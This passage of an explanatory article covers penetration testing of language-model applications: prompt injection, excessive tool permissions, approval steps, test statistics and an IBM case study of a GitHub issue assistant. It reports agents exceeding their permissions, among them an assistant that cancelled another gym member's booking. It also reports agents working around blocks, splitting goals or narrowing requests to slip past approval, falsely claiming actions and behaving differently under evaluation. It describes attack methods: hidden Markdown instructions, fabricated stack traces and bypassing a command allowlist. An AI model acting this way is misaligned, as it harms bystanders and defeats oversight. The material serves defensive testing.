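# Penetration Testing of Applications Built on Language Models: How Assessors Find Failures of Human Approval and Tool Permission

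## What assessors test in an application built on a language model

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, meant to show the owner its weaknesses before a criminal finds them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *CHECK penetration testing*, defines it as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". Companies have long bought such tests for their networks and websites, and they now also buy them for applications built on a language model, such as email assistants and coding helpers. In these applications, a model reads text, some of it written by strangers, and acts through other programs. Assessors focus particularly on what the model's tools may do and whether a person has to agree before they do it.

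### How a penetration test works

A penetration test carried out without permission is a crime. An engagement is an authorised security test with an agreed scope, time limit and written report, carried out by a person or team called the assessor. The scope lists what the assessor may attack. The UK government's guidance, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, requires explicit consent from any outside supplier whose software the test will examine. If the application uses a model rented from another company, that company is one such supplier. The guidance also advises customers to get the assessor's agreement to stop at once if the work disrupts the service.

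The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) tells organisations that buy tests under a UK government scheme to prepare by handing over architecture documents, creating test accounts, naming staff whom the assessor can reach throughout the test, and agreeing to a realistic amount of time for it.

IEEE's overview *Penetration Testing* describes three arrangements, which differ in how much the assessor knows at the start. A black-box assessor receives only the identity of the target. A white-box assessor gets full documentation and the source code, and a grey-box assessor gets something in between, such as an ordinary user's account. Black-box work feels more realistic, but the assessor can spend days finding out which tools a model can call, when the source code would list them in a minute. NCC Group, a security firm, recalls that everyone agreed in theory to assume a knowledgeable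 attacker, but that most tests were black-box anyway.

The report consists mainly of findings, each describing one weakness with evidence, a severity rating and a recommended fix. Under the UK guidance, the report should explain how severe the weaknesses are and how easily an attacker could exploit them. According to the *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, most tests involve looking for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would. After the customer makes repairs, the assessor can do a retest, attacking the same points again to see whether the repairs hold.

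Penetration testing an application differs from red-teaming a model, although people use "red-teaming" loosely. AppSec Labs' *AI and LLM Penetration Testing*, which describes the firm's own service, says that model red-teaming looks for harmful or biased output, while a penetration test examines the systems and data the model can reach, the account it acts under, and the damage an attacker could do by steering it. A chatbot with no tools or private data might produce appalling text and still give a penetration tester little to report. The firm adds that nearly all the serious findings it reports are in the integration, meaning the tools, credentials, scope of retrieval and handling of output. The firm sells these tests and so has an interest in the claim. But its reasoning is sound, because even a provider that trains its model well doesn't control which mailbox a customer connects it to.

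### The parts of the application

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, has a widely used list of risks. One entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, gives the simple example of a personal assistant with access to someone's mailbox. Its only job is to summarise incoming email, but the developer used a ready-made mail plugin that can both read and send messages.

Suppose the owner asks which emails came in overnight. The application assembles a prompt, the whole text that the model will process, from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the owner's question and a description of each available tool. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. Here it requests the newest messages. The software, not the model, contacts the mail server and presents a credential, typically a token that the owner granted when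 installing the assistant. The mail server uses that credential to determine what the software may read or change. Tool permission means what a tool may reach and change, and with whose credentials. The messages come back as retrieved content, and the software adds them to the prompt, next to the developer's instructions. The model then writes its summary or makes another tool call.

The approval step and the logs also matter to an assessor. An approval step, also called human-in-the-loop, requires a person to agree before an action runs. OWASP's assistant has none before its send function. David C, an NCSC technical director who publishes under that name, recommends in the 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Assessors also need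 logs because a model can write that it has sent a message when none was sent, and only the log or the receiving mailbox can show what happened.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not give. In the direct form, the person using the application types the text, as when a customer tries to argue a shop's chatbot out of its rules. In the indirect form, the text is in content that the model reads, and its author needs no access to the application. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The mailbox assistant is more exposed, since anyone who knows the owner's address can send text that the model will read.

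SQL injection is a similar, older problem, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a command to the database behind it. Developers prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that the comparison is misleading because a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from a single sequence of tokens that includes the system prompt, the owner's question and the stranger's email. Developers can mark the email as data and train the model to give the system prompt priority. Both measures make an attack less likely to work, but neither is a rule that software enforces. David C is even warier of filters that look for known hostile phrases, because an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

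Prompt injection still matters, even though recent models resist it much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic described in a July 2026 system card. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. But progress has been uneven. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection.

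These figures show a change in the odds that any one hostile email succeeds. But a sender can easily keep trying, and a 2% success rate is uncomfortable when a single success exposes a whole inbox. David C advises treating prompt injection as a risk that will remain and limiting what it can do, and AppSec Labs likewise calls it a permanent property of language models. An assessor therefore needs to establish both that the model can be made to misbehave and what that misbehaviour can reach.

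### Borrowed authority

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at a commercial timesharing company whose customers shared a compiler. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The staff had also given the compiler permission to write to its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write to that directory.

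A confused deputy is a program induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. In Hardy's example, a customer used the compiler to overwrite a billing file that the customer could not have overwritten directly. Hardy found no faulty line of code, since the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the licence. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people might have had good reason to write there.

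The mailbox assistant goes wrong in much the same way. Code that summarises email does little harm until a developer adds a tool that can send it. After that, any stranger's message could lead the assistant to misuse its owner's authority. The problem is harder to fix in a language model, which David C calls an "inherently confusable deputy". The company changed its system so that the compiler could state, for each file it opened, whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. Hardy preferred a design in which permission to write to a file comes with the reference to it. The company's fix depends on a program that can tell whose authority it should use, and a model cannot do so reliably because a hostile email can also influence what it records as its owner's wishes.

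Testers already used the term "privilege escalation" for gaining access that the application should have withheld. OWASP's *Testing for Privilege escalation (OTG-AUTHZ-003)*, from an older guide to testing web applications, calls it vertical when someone gains the rights of a more powerful account, such as an administrator's, and horizontal when someone gains access to what belongs to another user at the same level, such as another customer's details in an online bank.

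Horizontal and vertical privilege escalation can both happen through a model without any prompt injection. If a company runs the mailbox assistant for all its staff under one service account that can open every mailbox, an employee who asks about a colleague's mail may get it, which is horizontal escalation. If the same account can change mail settings for the whole company, the employee may be able to act as an administrator, which is vertical escalation. In both cases, retrieval and tool calls run with the application's rights when they should run with the user's, a failure that AppSec Labs reports more often than any other.

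### Excessive agency, and how to break the chain

OWASP's name for the design fault behind these cases is excessive agency, which the 2026 edition of its list ranks third, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reported. An application has excessive agency when it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. The cause of the model's error makes no difference to the definition. A model that deletes the wrong folder because it misread a vague request counts as much as one that an attacker has steered. OWASP gives three root causes, with examples:

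- Excessive functionality. A developer wants the model to read documents from a repository and picks an extension that can also modify and delete them.
- Excessive permissions. A tool that should only read a database connects to it under an identity that may also update, insert and delete records.
- Excessive autonomy. A tool deletes a user's documents without any confirmation from the user.

A tool's functionality is the set of operations it offers to the model, while its permissions are what the connected system allows the tool's account to do. A mail tool might offer only reading but hold a credential that would let anyone who stole it send and delete mail.

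The leak depends on all three of the mailbox assistant's faults. An attacker emails the owner a message that contains instructions for the model. When the assistant reads the message during its normal work, the model follows the instructions and uses the mail tool to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Forwarding the information requires a send function, a credential that allows sending, and no step where a person must approve the email.

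Suppose the developer replaces the plugin with one that only reads mail. The model may still follow the hostile text and search the inbox, but if it tries to call a send function, the software has none to run. The developer could instead keep the plugin and use OAuth, a standard way for users to grant an application limited access to an account, to obtain a read-only token. The software then passes on the request to send, but the mail service rejects it. The rejection can also be logged, which is useful because, as David C points out, attackers usually have to refine an attack, and failed tool calls can give them away early. A third option is to leave the function and the credential alone and add an approval step, so that the assistant only drafts messages and the owner must review and send each one. The stolen information then stays in a draft addressed to a stranger unless the owner sends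 it.

Removing the send function or the credential that allows sending is a stronger repair than adding an approval step, because it blocks the message whether or not anyone is paying attention. An approval step works only if the owner sees the true recipient and the full text, and still reads carefully by the fortieth draft of the day. OWASP places the approval step in the tool that performs the action or in the system behind that tool. An instruction in the system prompt to ask first would be much weaker, since it is only text that a hostile email can override.

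The two stronger fixes are possible here only because the product just summarises. An assistant that also answers mail needs the send function and a credential that allows sending, so it relies much more on approval. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app makers, lists sending messages among the actions that should always need explicit approval, along with deleting data, making purchases and changing critical settings.

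None of the three repairs prevents the injection itself, so the model may still write a false summary that suits the attacker. Data can also sometimes leave by routes other than the send function. AppSec Labs also tests whether data can leave inside a link, an image or a call to another tool, which is one reason it maps every tool the model can reach. OWASP treats logging and rate limits as weaker than the three repairs, because a cap on outgoing messages would reduce the damage without preventing the leak.

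If the assessor retests the repair by sending the hostile email again and the model ignores it, the assessor has learned little, because the model might comply on the next attempt. The assessor has much better evidence that the repair works if the model tries to send a message and the mail service rejects the request, or if the draft is still waiting for the owner's decision.

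## How an engagement is planned, run and scored

Assessors test these applications in roughly the same order as other software. The OWASP AI Exchange guide *AI security testing* divides the work into eight steps, from setting the scope to retesting. The work is harder than testing other software because a model with tools can take actions that nobody planned, and an attack that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth.

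### Rules of engagement

An agent is a model that plans its own steps, uses tools, looks at the results and adjusts. ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) describes what a law firm identifies before testing one: the test accounts, the environments and data in scope, the prohibited actions, the conditions for stopping, and the procedure for escalating an urgent finding.

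These rules mainly restrain the assessor in an ordinary engagement, but when the target is an agent, they have to restrain the application too. ZwillGen often gives the agent a goal without saying how to reach it, blocks the obvious method, and watches whether the agent asks for clarification, stops, or treats the block as a technical problem to get around. The firm reports that agents repeatedly did things its testers had neither requested nor anticipated.

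ZwillGen also retells a news story about an Australian gym member who asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant tested a cancellation function on another member's hold, which cancelled it and moved the assistant's own user up the waiting list. If this had happened during an engagement with real accounts, a stranger would have lost a place because of the test. An assessor therefore needs several test accounts, including some that stand in for bystanders. The stop condition must also be enforced from outside the agent, for example by revoking its credentials, because the model may not follow an instruction to stop.

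The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. A cut-down demo might lack the permission that makes an attack possible. A copy with production settings and invented data is a reasonable compromise, although it becomes less accurate whenever the developers change the live product.

The customer and the assessor should also agree in advance how much testing is enough. OWASP AI Exchange suggests defining which parts of the system to test, how deeply, and with how many attack inputs, and then reporting any untested area as a finding. Otherwise a customer could mistake a short report for evidence that the product is safe.

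### Mapping tools, credentials and roles

Bright Security, a testing vendor, says most test programmes begin by collecting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions. It recommends mapping the model's authority first. The assessor lists every tool the model can call, the operations each tool offers, the credential it uses and everything that credential would permit. The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, counts API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys and logged-in sessions as credentials, as well as passwords.

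According to ZwillGen, this mapping often shows, before any attack, that the system can do more than its product team intended. A convenience feature for inspecting files or installing a software package may look harmless until the agent combines it with other tools, so the assessor has to consider combinations as well as individual tools.

Assessors next draw up a matrix of user roles against tools. A scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK shows why this helps. An organisation gives an agent broad write access to company devices so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent, in a single request, to install a patch and delete the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. A matrix for this agent might begin as follows.

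| Who is asking | Install an approved patch | Delete firewall logs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee | Refuse | Refuse |
| IT administrator | Allow | Hold until another person approves |

Each cell is a prediction that the assessor can test. If the employee's request to delete the logs succeeds, the finding is vertical privilege escalation. The agencies also mention a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. A matrix for the bot would need a column for other people's data, and unauthorized access to that data would be horizontal escalation.

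The assessor should test each cell through the model and then without it. OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending tool requests directly to the layer that checks access. If that layer accepts the deletion request under an ordinary employee's identity, the permission is wrong, even if the model reliably refuses such requests. This test also exposes restrictions that exist only in the system prompt. The agencies warn about systems that check permission once at start-up and then reuse the result, so it is worth withdrawing a right partway through a session and repeating the request.

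### Data flows between trust zones

A trust zone is a part of a system whose data and components deserve the same degree of trust. In the mailbox assistant from the previous section, the developer's instructions, the owner's private mail and a stranger's incoming message belong to three different zones. The assessor diagrams every data flow between zones, looking for places where a stranger's text can reach a model with authority or where private data can get out. The security firm Trail of Bits used a trust-zone model when it audited the Comet browser.

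OWASP AI Exchange counts the user's messages, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents as entry points. Tool outputs can contain text written by strangers, as when a mail tool returns an email, but they are easy to overlook because developers tend to think of a tool as their own software.

The assessor tests retrieval separately by querying the search index directly with different users' credentials and comparing the results with what each user may see in the original system. If the index returns a forbidden passage, the application fails the test even if the model leaves it out of its answer, because the access controls have already failed to block it.

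### Controlled tests with harmless markers

The assessor now places test content somewhere an outsider could, such as in an incoming email or a shared document, and follows its effects through the system. The assessor designs the content to cause a harmless outcome that is easy to recognise. For the mailbox assistant, the assessor could put a unique, meaningless phrase in a test inbox instead of a real secret. The attack succeeds if the phrase arrives in a second mailbox that the assessor controls.

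OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking the route in stages. The assessor first confirms that the controls work in normal use, since a control that was already broken looks the same as one the attack defeated. Next, the assessor checks that the test document passes through the real intake process and that retrieval finds it. The assessor then tests whether the model acts on it. Without the intake and retrieval checks, a negative result could mean either that the model received the text but didn't act on it or that it never received it. The assessor keeps production filters on throughout.

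A model that resists one hostile message may still fail later in a long conversation, so OWASP AI Exchange advises running single-message and many-message tests separately.

Assessors need to test the person who approves actions as well as the software. OWASP AI Exchange suggests checking whether urgent wording, confusion or a high volume of requests leads people to approve what they would normally refuse. These tests are harder to run than the others because volunteers who know they are in a security test will probably read more carefully than they do at work.

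### The evidence for a finding

A model's reply doesn't reliably show what the model did. *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), an article from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, gives the example of an agent that replies, "I will disable the firewall." The agent may have disabled it, made a request that the software rejected, or done nothing. A model can also write a refusal after the tool call has run.

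The assessor therefore looks for records of four events:

1. The model requested the tool call.
2. The surrounding software allowed it.
3. The tool ran.
4. Something changed in the connected system.

If the records stop at the first event, the assessor has learned that an outsider can steer the model and that the control worked. This belongs in the report, but it is much less serious than a message in the second mailbox or a new administrator account. Bright Security warns against rating a strange response as critical when the attack could not reach a protected action or asset. The response counts as evidence when it is itself the harm, for example when it shows one customer another customer's data.

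The records also have to identify who requested each action. In another of the government agencies' scenarios, an attacker approves payments through a trusted procurement agent, and the audit logs look legitimate because they carry the agent's identity. An assessor could use such logs to prove that the agent approved a payment, but not that the wrong person caused it. OWASP AI Exchange adds a test of whether an agent under attack can suppress or alter its logs. ZwillGen keeps the prompts, plans, tool calls, timestamps, logs, configuration changes and screenshots for each finding so the customer can reproduce it.

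### Severity, report and retest

For agents, OWASP AI Exchange bases priority on how much the system can do on its own, whether the effect persists across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can undo it. For example, a user can easily delete an unwanted draft in the mailbox assistant but can't recall a sent message.

A finding's score also depends on how likely the attack is. OWASP AI Exchange tells assessors to assume that attackers already know the attack inputs. An attack is then likely whenever an outsider can type directly into the application. With indirect prompt injection, likelihood depends on whether the attacker can get text into the data the application reads without being noticed. Almost anyone can send an email, but editing a company's internal wiki usually takes an employee's account. If the attack triggers an alert and staff can respond in time,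 the customer may reasonably accept the remaining risk. OWASP AI Exchange cautions against dismissing a severe outcome just because it was rare in testing.

It lists these severity factors without weights, so two competent assessors could rate the same finding differently. The reasons for a rating are therefore more useful to the customer than the rating itself.

ZwillGen also separates findings by cause, because different causes need different repairs. The causes are conventional security vulnerabilities, unsafe model behaviour, defects in the software that coordinates the model and its tools, and product-design choices that affect security. Developers can repair a vulnerable endpoint, but a model that persists indefinitely may need further evaluation and tuning, and an interface that lets many small actions add up to a large one may need a better approval step.

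The report should state how often each attack succeeded, for example "the message left the mailbox in 3 of 60 runs". This is much more informative to the customer than "vulnerable", and the retest results can be compared with it. If the customer fixed the problem by removing a permission, the assessor can retest with only a few direct requests to the access layer. If the fix was a reworded system prompt, the assessor has to run the attack many times.

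### How many runs are enough

Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds in one run. It fails in that run with probability 1 − p, and it fails in all of n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that testing reveals the flaw is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an attack works in 5% of runs, ten runs give only a 40% chance of seeing it work, and 59 runs give about 95%. If it works in 1% of runs, the assessor needs 299 runs for the same 95% chance. That takes a lot of time if each run involves a long task and someone has to inspect the result.

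If an attack fails in all 59 runs, assessors can rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 5%. A rate well below that could still be unacceptable for a product that reads thousands of emails from strangers every day.

The formula assumes that p stays the same, that the runs are independent and that the assessor notices every success, but any of these assumptions can fail. An agent with memory may carry something over from one run to the next, and a provider may update the model halfway through the week. Differences between accounts can be a bigger problem. If an attack always works on one account in twenty and never on the others, its average success rate is 5%, but 59 runs on a single randomly chosen account have only a 5% chance of revealing it. It is better to spread the runs over different accounts, documents and tasks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners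 also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, in which case p in the test differs from p in the live product.

An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption more thoroughly. After a failure, the attacker can study the response, reword the message and try again, so the chance of success changes between attempts and depends on earlier results. Suppose the chance rises in steps of five percentage points, from 5% on the first attempt to 50% on the tenth. The attacker then has about a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, compared with 40% if the chance had stayed at 5%. Fifty-nine failures of one fixed message therefore put an upper limit on that message's chance of success but provide very little evidence about the attacker's tenth revision.

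Assessors can narrow this gap by varying their inputs, as OWASP AI Exchange recommends, though it considers resistance to such variations little reassurance. Tools that generate variations are widely available, so this resistance mainly deters people who make no effort. The government agencies recommend best-of-N sampling, which draws out more of an agent's behaviour by sampling several responses to the same prompt and selecting the best. Neither method establishes the most a patient attacker could achieve.

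### What the published guides require

The guides differ in how far they go on tool permission and approval. OWASP released version 1.0 of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. OWASP still lists the guide as an incubator project, its label for early work. The guide's repository contains 32 tests in four groups, covering the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. APP-01 concerns direct prompt injection, APP-02 indirect prompt injection and APP-06 the limits of an agent's behaviour.

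A third-party summary by mastepanoski, in *owasp-ai-testing*, gives the aims and remedies of each test. The remedies for APP-01 include keeping a person involved in critical operations, and those for APP-02 include limiting actions triggered by outside data to the rights the task needs (least privilege). In APP-06, the most extensive of the three, the assessor checks the permission boundary of each capability, attempts unauthorised tool calls, verifies that high-impact actions require human approval, and tries to combine low-privilege actions to produce a serious effect.

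The warning sign that mastepanoski gives for APP-06 is a missing approval step. An assessor looking for that would catch a mailbox assistant that sends email without asking, but would miss one that asks and shows the wrong recipient. For APP-01 and APP-02, the signs of failure include the model merely following injected instructions, so an assessor who relies on them still has to establish what the tools did. Permission problems are also spread across the guide. The tests for plugin boundary violations and capability misuse are in the infrastructure group, so an engagement limited to the application tests would skip them.

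The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (May 2025) deals specifically with agents. A third-party summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, lists its twelve categories. The first, on authorisation and control hijacking, covers permission escalation, role inheritance (where an agent takes on the rights of another role), least privilege, complete audit trails and the separation of control from execution. An assessor might temporarily raise an agent's rights, then lower them and check whether the agent can still use the higher ones.

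The second category, "checker-out-of-the-loop", covers cases where the person who should be supervising the agent is absent or uninformed. The assessor simulates a breach of an operating limit, such as one used in aviation, and measures how quickly the agent detects and reports that the human checker is unavailable. This test is useful for a system that runs unattended, but less so for an email or coding assistant, whose user is usually present and clicking "approve". For these assistants, the more common question is whether the request on the screen matches the action that will follow, and the summary lists no test for that.

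The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists risks such as tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, and exploitation of the trust that people place in agents. An assessor can use it to check a plan for major omissions, but it doesn't explain how to run an engagement. The tool maker Promptfoo partly addresses this by matching entries to automated attacks. Its tests for memory and context poisoning, where an attacker corrupts what an agent remembers, include checks for leaks between sessions and for indirect prompt injection. What counts as a pass depends on what a particular product's tools can reach, so a general list can't define it.

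ZwillGen's findings suggest that the guides should add tests for three ways approval can fail. The firm has seen agents split a consequential goal into ordinary-looking steps, describe an approval request too narrowly, or continue through actions that each look low-risk but have a large combined effect. In each case an approval step exists, and the person approving may well be using it properly. ZwillGen names no clients and gives no counts, so its account supports adding these tests but doesn't show how often applications would fail them.

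### What government guidance expects

The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also says that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs human approval. Assessors can test this rule directly. The design fails if the model can avoid the approval step by labelling its own action low-risk.

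The agencies want prior approval for any high-impact action, with checkpoints where mistakes would do serious damage, such as system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They recommend regular penetration tests of agent behaviour and regular assessments of whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including human approval, but their guidance sets no pass mark. They warn that many evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use, and that such gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

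The NCSC issued interim advice, which it plans to replace with formal guidance, after several incidents in which AI models acted in unsanctioned or unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the NCSC told organisations not to rely only on a model's or agent framework's built-in safeguards. For higher-risk uses, it recommended sandboxes, blocking network connections by default where possible, and allowlists for the connections an agent needs. Each agent should have its own identity and, where possible, short-lived credentials. A named person should be responsible for its operation, and staff should be able to halt it immediately. An assessor can test most of this directly, for instance by trying a credential after it should have expired or asking the operator to stop the agent mid-task.

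Under a standard from the Digital Transformation Agency, Australian government bodies must test agents against unexpected inputs, which includes ensuring that agents stay within their set constraints and access controls.

### What automated tools cover

Running hundreds of trials by hand is impractical, so assessors use software to send the inputs and sort the results. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examined one of the best-known tools, Microsoft's open-source Python Risk Identification Toolkit (PyRIT). PyRIT takes attack prompts from a dataset, sends them to a target, records the exchange and scores the answers. It can also use a second model to adapt the attack over several turns.

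The evaluators connected PyRIT to GPT-4 and Azure OpenAI services and compared its features with what agent testing requires. They found that it fully supports sending prompts in batches, holding adversarial conversations, transforming inputs, scoring and logging. It only partly supports testing for tool misuse, because it can score what a model writes about a tool but can't observe the tool call. It doesn't track an agent's internal state, and it tests one target at a time, so it can't examine how several agents coordinate.

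The evaluation lists role escalation as a supported test, but PyRIT only simulates roles and permissions. A prompt may tell the model that it is now an administrator, and PyRIT can score whether the model responds as if that were true, but no access system grants or refuses anything. The test measures how easily someone can persuade the model, so it can't confirm or rule out privilege escalation in the application. To check for privilege escalation, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends connecting the agent to telemetry that records its tool calls, then comparing what the agent wrote with what it did.

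The evaluators put PyRIT's coverage at over 95% for core red-teaming, 80% for prompt-level agent tests and 40% for validating a whole agent system. They show no calculation, so these numbers are best read as a ranking. They also describe PyRIT as an aid to human experts, who still have to choose the objectives, find a model that doesn't refuse to write attacks, and judge whether the scoring model works well.

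An appendix contains a test plan with 20 prompts each for tool misuse and false memories. Its hypothesis is that a well-guarded model will comply less than 5% of the time. Twenty prompts are too few to establish that. Even if the model complies with none of them and they count as equivalent trials, its true compliance rate could be nearly 14% at 95% confidence. A model that complies 10% of the time would comply with none of the 20 prompts in about 12% of such tests.

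Retests need a different tool. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness* is an incubator project for turning known abuse cases into tests that run automatically whenever developers change a prompt, model, tool, memory or approval flow. Its first planned scenarios include approval bypass, privilege escalation and unauthorised outbound actions. Its design includes execution traces and a component that checks them against fixed security rules. For the mailbox assistant, one such rule could be that no message is sent without a recorded approval for that recipient and text. This would test the assistant's action directly, whereas PyRIT scores its reply.

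As of May 2026, OWASP's description of the harness was mostly plans, and the first-year goal was a narrow core. Even when complete, the harness will repeat attacks that someone has already found. That is useful when, as often happens, a developer changes an approval flow and unknowingly brings back an old weakness, but finding new weaknesses will still require an assessor.

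## A GitHub issue assistant tested by IBM Research

Researchers have mostly looked for weaknesses in open-source agents. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on proprietary products. They wanted to know whether stricter coding standards and formal reviews had made these products safer. One was a platform for building agents. The other was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes repairs. Someone with permission only to open bug reports could influence the assistant's proposed repairs and run programs on the machines that hosted it.

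### How the assistant worked

GitHub is a website where developers keep code in repositories and discuss faults in threads called issues. On a public repository, almost anyone can open an issue. The assistant created a set of special tags when an owner installed it. It started work on an issue when a developer applied one of these tags.

In the localisation phase, the application sent the text of the issue, all its comments and a copy of the repository to one or more agents. Each agent looked for the code responsible and described a fix in words, such as adding a check at a certain line. A judge, which could be a majority vote or another model, chose one answer, and the application posted it as a comment on the issue.

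The editing phase ran only if the owner had enabled it and someone applied an editing tag. Agents then turned the recommendation into code, and a judge model picked one version. The assistant returned that version as a comment or as a pull request, a proposed change that a developer can review and then merge or reject.

Using several agents and a judge is a sensible way to catch a mistake that one agent makes by chance. It probably helps much less against prompt injection, because every agent reads the same hostile text.

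The agents had file tools, which were fixed functions for browsing and reading files, and a terminal tool, which ran text commands on the host machine, subject to a filter. The agents used open models that the developers hosted themselves.

The assessors worked on a cloud copy of the assistant in an isolated pre-production environment, so the test couldn't disrupt the live service. They also had the application's code and a diagram of its infrastructure. Eykholt and colleagues say this access only made the work faster, since a determined attacker could infer much the same information from outside. They didn't repeat the test without the code, but one of their findings makes the claim plausible. The assistant was publicly available and posted detailed feedback on an issue even when an injection had failed, so an attacker could install it on a private repository and refine the attack there.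 The victim wouldn't see the failed attempts, which David C points out can give an attacker away.

### The threat model

The assessors considered two kinds of attacker, an outside contributor and a malicious owner. An outside contributor can read a repository's code and file issues but can't change the code or the settings. This attacker has to wait for an owner, who may be acting in good faith, to tag the hostile issue. An owner has write access to the repository and can edit its code, tag issues and merge pull requests. Because a malicious owner already controls that repository, the assessors looked at what else they could reach through the assistant.

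They also distinguished two targets, one of which was any repository that the attacker couldn't write to. There, the attacker might want to introduce a patch that damages the project directly, introduce one that later harms other software that depends on the project, or obtain confidential material from a private repository.

The other target was the hosting platform. The application ran in the company's internal production clusters, while the models ran on separate, isolated machines. An attacker might want to run their own code on the platform and perhaps move from there to other internal systems. They might also want to steal API keys, credentials or the application's source code.

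Human approval gives a reviewer a chance to stop a bad patch, because the patch does nothing until someone merges it. But an attack on the platform happens while the assistant is still analysing the issue, before there is any patch to review.

### Trusting the report over the code

The assistant compared the issue's error messages, suggested edits and stack traces (lists of the functions running when a program failed) with its copy of the repository, but didn't try to reproduce the reported bug. When the issue and the repository disagreed, it often treated the issue as correct.

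An outside contributor could therefore report an error that the code could not produce and include instructions to edit the local copy until it matched the report. The terminal tool allowed such edits. They never changed the original repository, but the assistant then worked from the altered copy, so the edits could affect its patch or its description of the fix.

A developer who received a stack trace that didn't match the code would probably ask which version the reporter was using. The assistant had no such step, and it also had permission to change the code it was supposed to check the report against. Localising a bug mostly involves reading code, so a read-only copy would have removed that permission with little effect on the assistant's work. Reproducing the bug would be a better check on the report, but it means running code that a stranger may have influenced, which is only safe in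 a proper sandbox.

### The rendered page and the raw text

People write GitHub issues in Markdown, a simple formatting language that the site converts into a web page. The raw text can include content that doesn't appear on the page. The owner saw the page and the assistant received the raw text, so the assessors could hide instructions for the model in an issue that looked ordinary when the owner was deciding whether to tag it.

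Reading the rendered page more carefully would not have helped the owner, because the approval step showed the owner one document and gave the model another. A coding assistant's approval dialog can similarly misdescribe the action that follows.

The remedy is to make the model's input match what the person sees. GitHub requires all context guiding its own hosted agents to be visible to the person who starts them. Its coding agent shows which files the context came from and tries to remove invisible or masked text before the model receives it. The removal only works for hiding methods that the filter recognises. Building the model's input from the rendered page would be stricter, because the person and the model would then start from the same text.

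Neither approach would deal with false information that isn't hidden, such as a made-up stack trace, which the assistant tended to treat as real.

### A filter that checked text

The developers knew that the terminal tool was risky and worked hard to restrict it. They allowed only commands on a list, which left out those they considered dangerous. They also banned certain options of the permitted commands and blocked the shell's redirection operators, which send output to files. The tool used a proper parser to break each command into its parts before checking it.

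The weak point was the allowlist, which the developers had drawn up from the commands that the assistant used most often in benchmark evaluations, so it reflected what was useful for fixing bugs. Several of these utilities have lesser-known features that can start other programs, and the assessors used them to run code of their choice through commands that the filter accepted. The matching was also crude in places, and once a command matched the allowlist, the tool skipped the check against the list of forbidden commands.

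Eykholt and colleagues treat this as a general limit of pattern matching, and they are probably right. The filter checked whether a command looked like a permitted one, but not what the command would do. The developers could have banned each feature that the assessors found, but to be safe they would have needed to know every feature of every listed program, including those added in later versions.

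Companies that sell coding assistants now say much the same about their own filters. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". It also says that a rule blocking a command isn't a security boundary around the program, and recommends sandboxing for limits that shouldn't depend on the command's wording. Cursor's *LLM safety and controls* describes the product's allowlist as "best-effort, not a security boundary". These statements are more credible because vendors have little reason to play down their own controls.

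An allowlist still helps prevent accidents and spares users from approving harmless commands. The mistake was making it the main barrier between a stranger's text and the host machine. For a product this narrow, a few more fixed functions like the existing file tools might have made the terminal unnecessary.

### From one issue to other repositories

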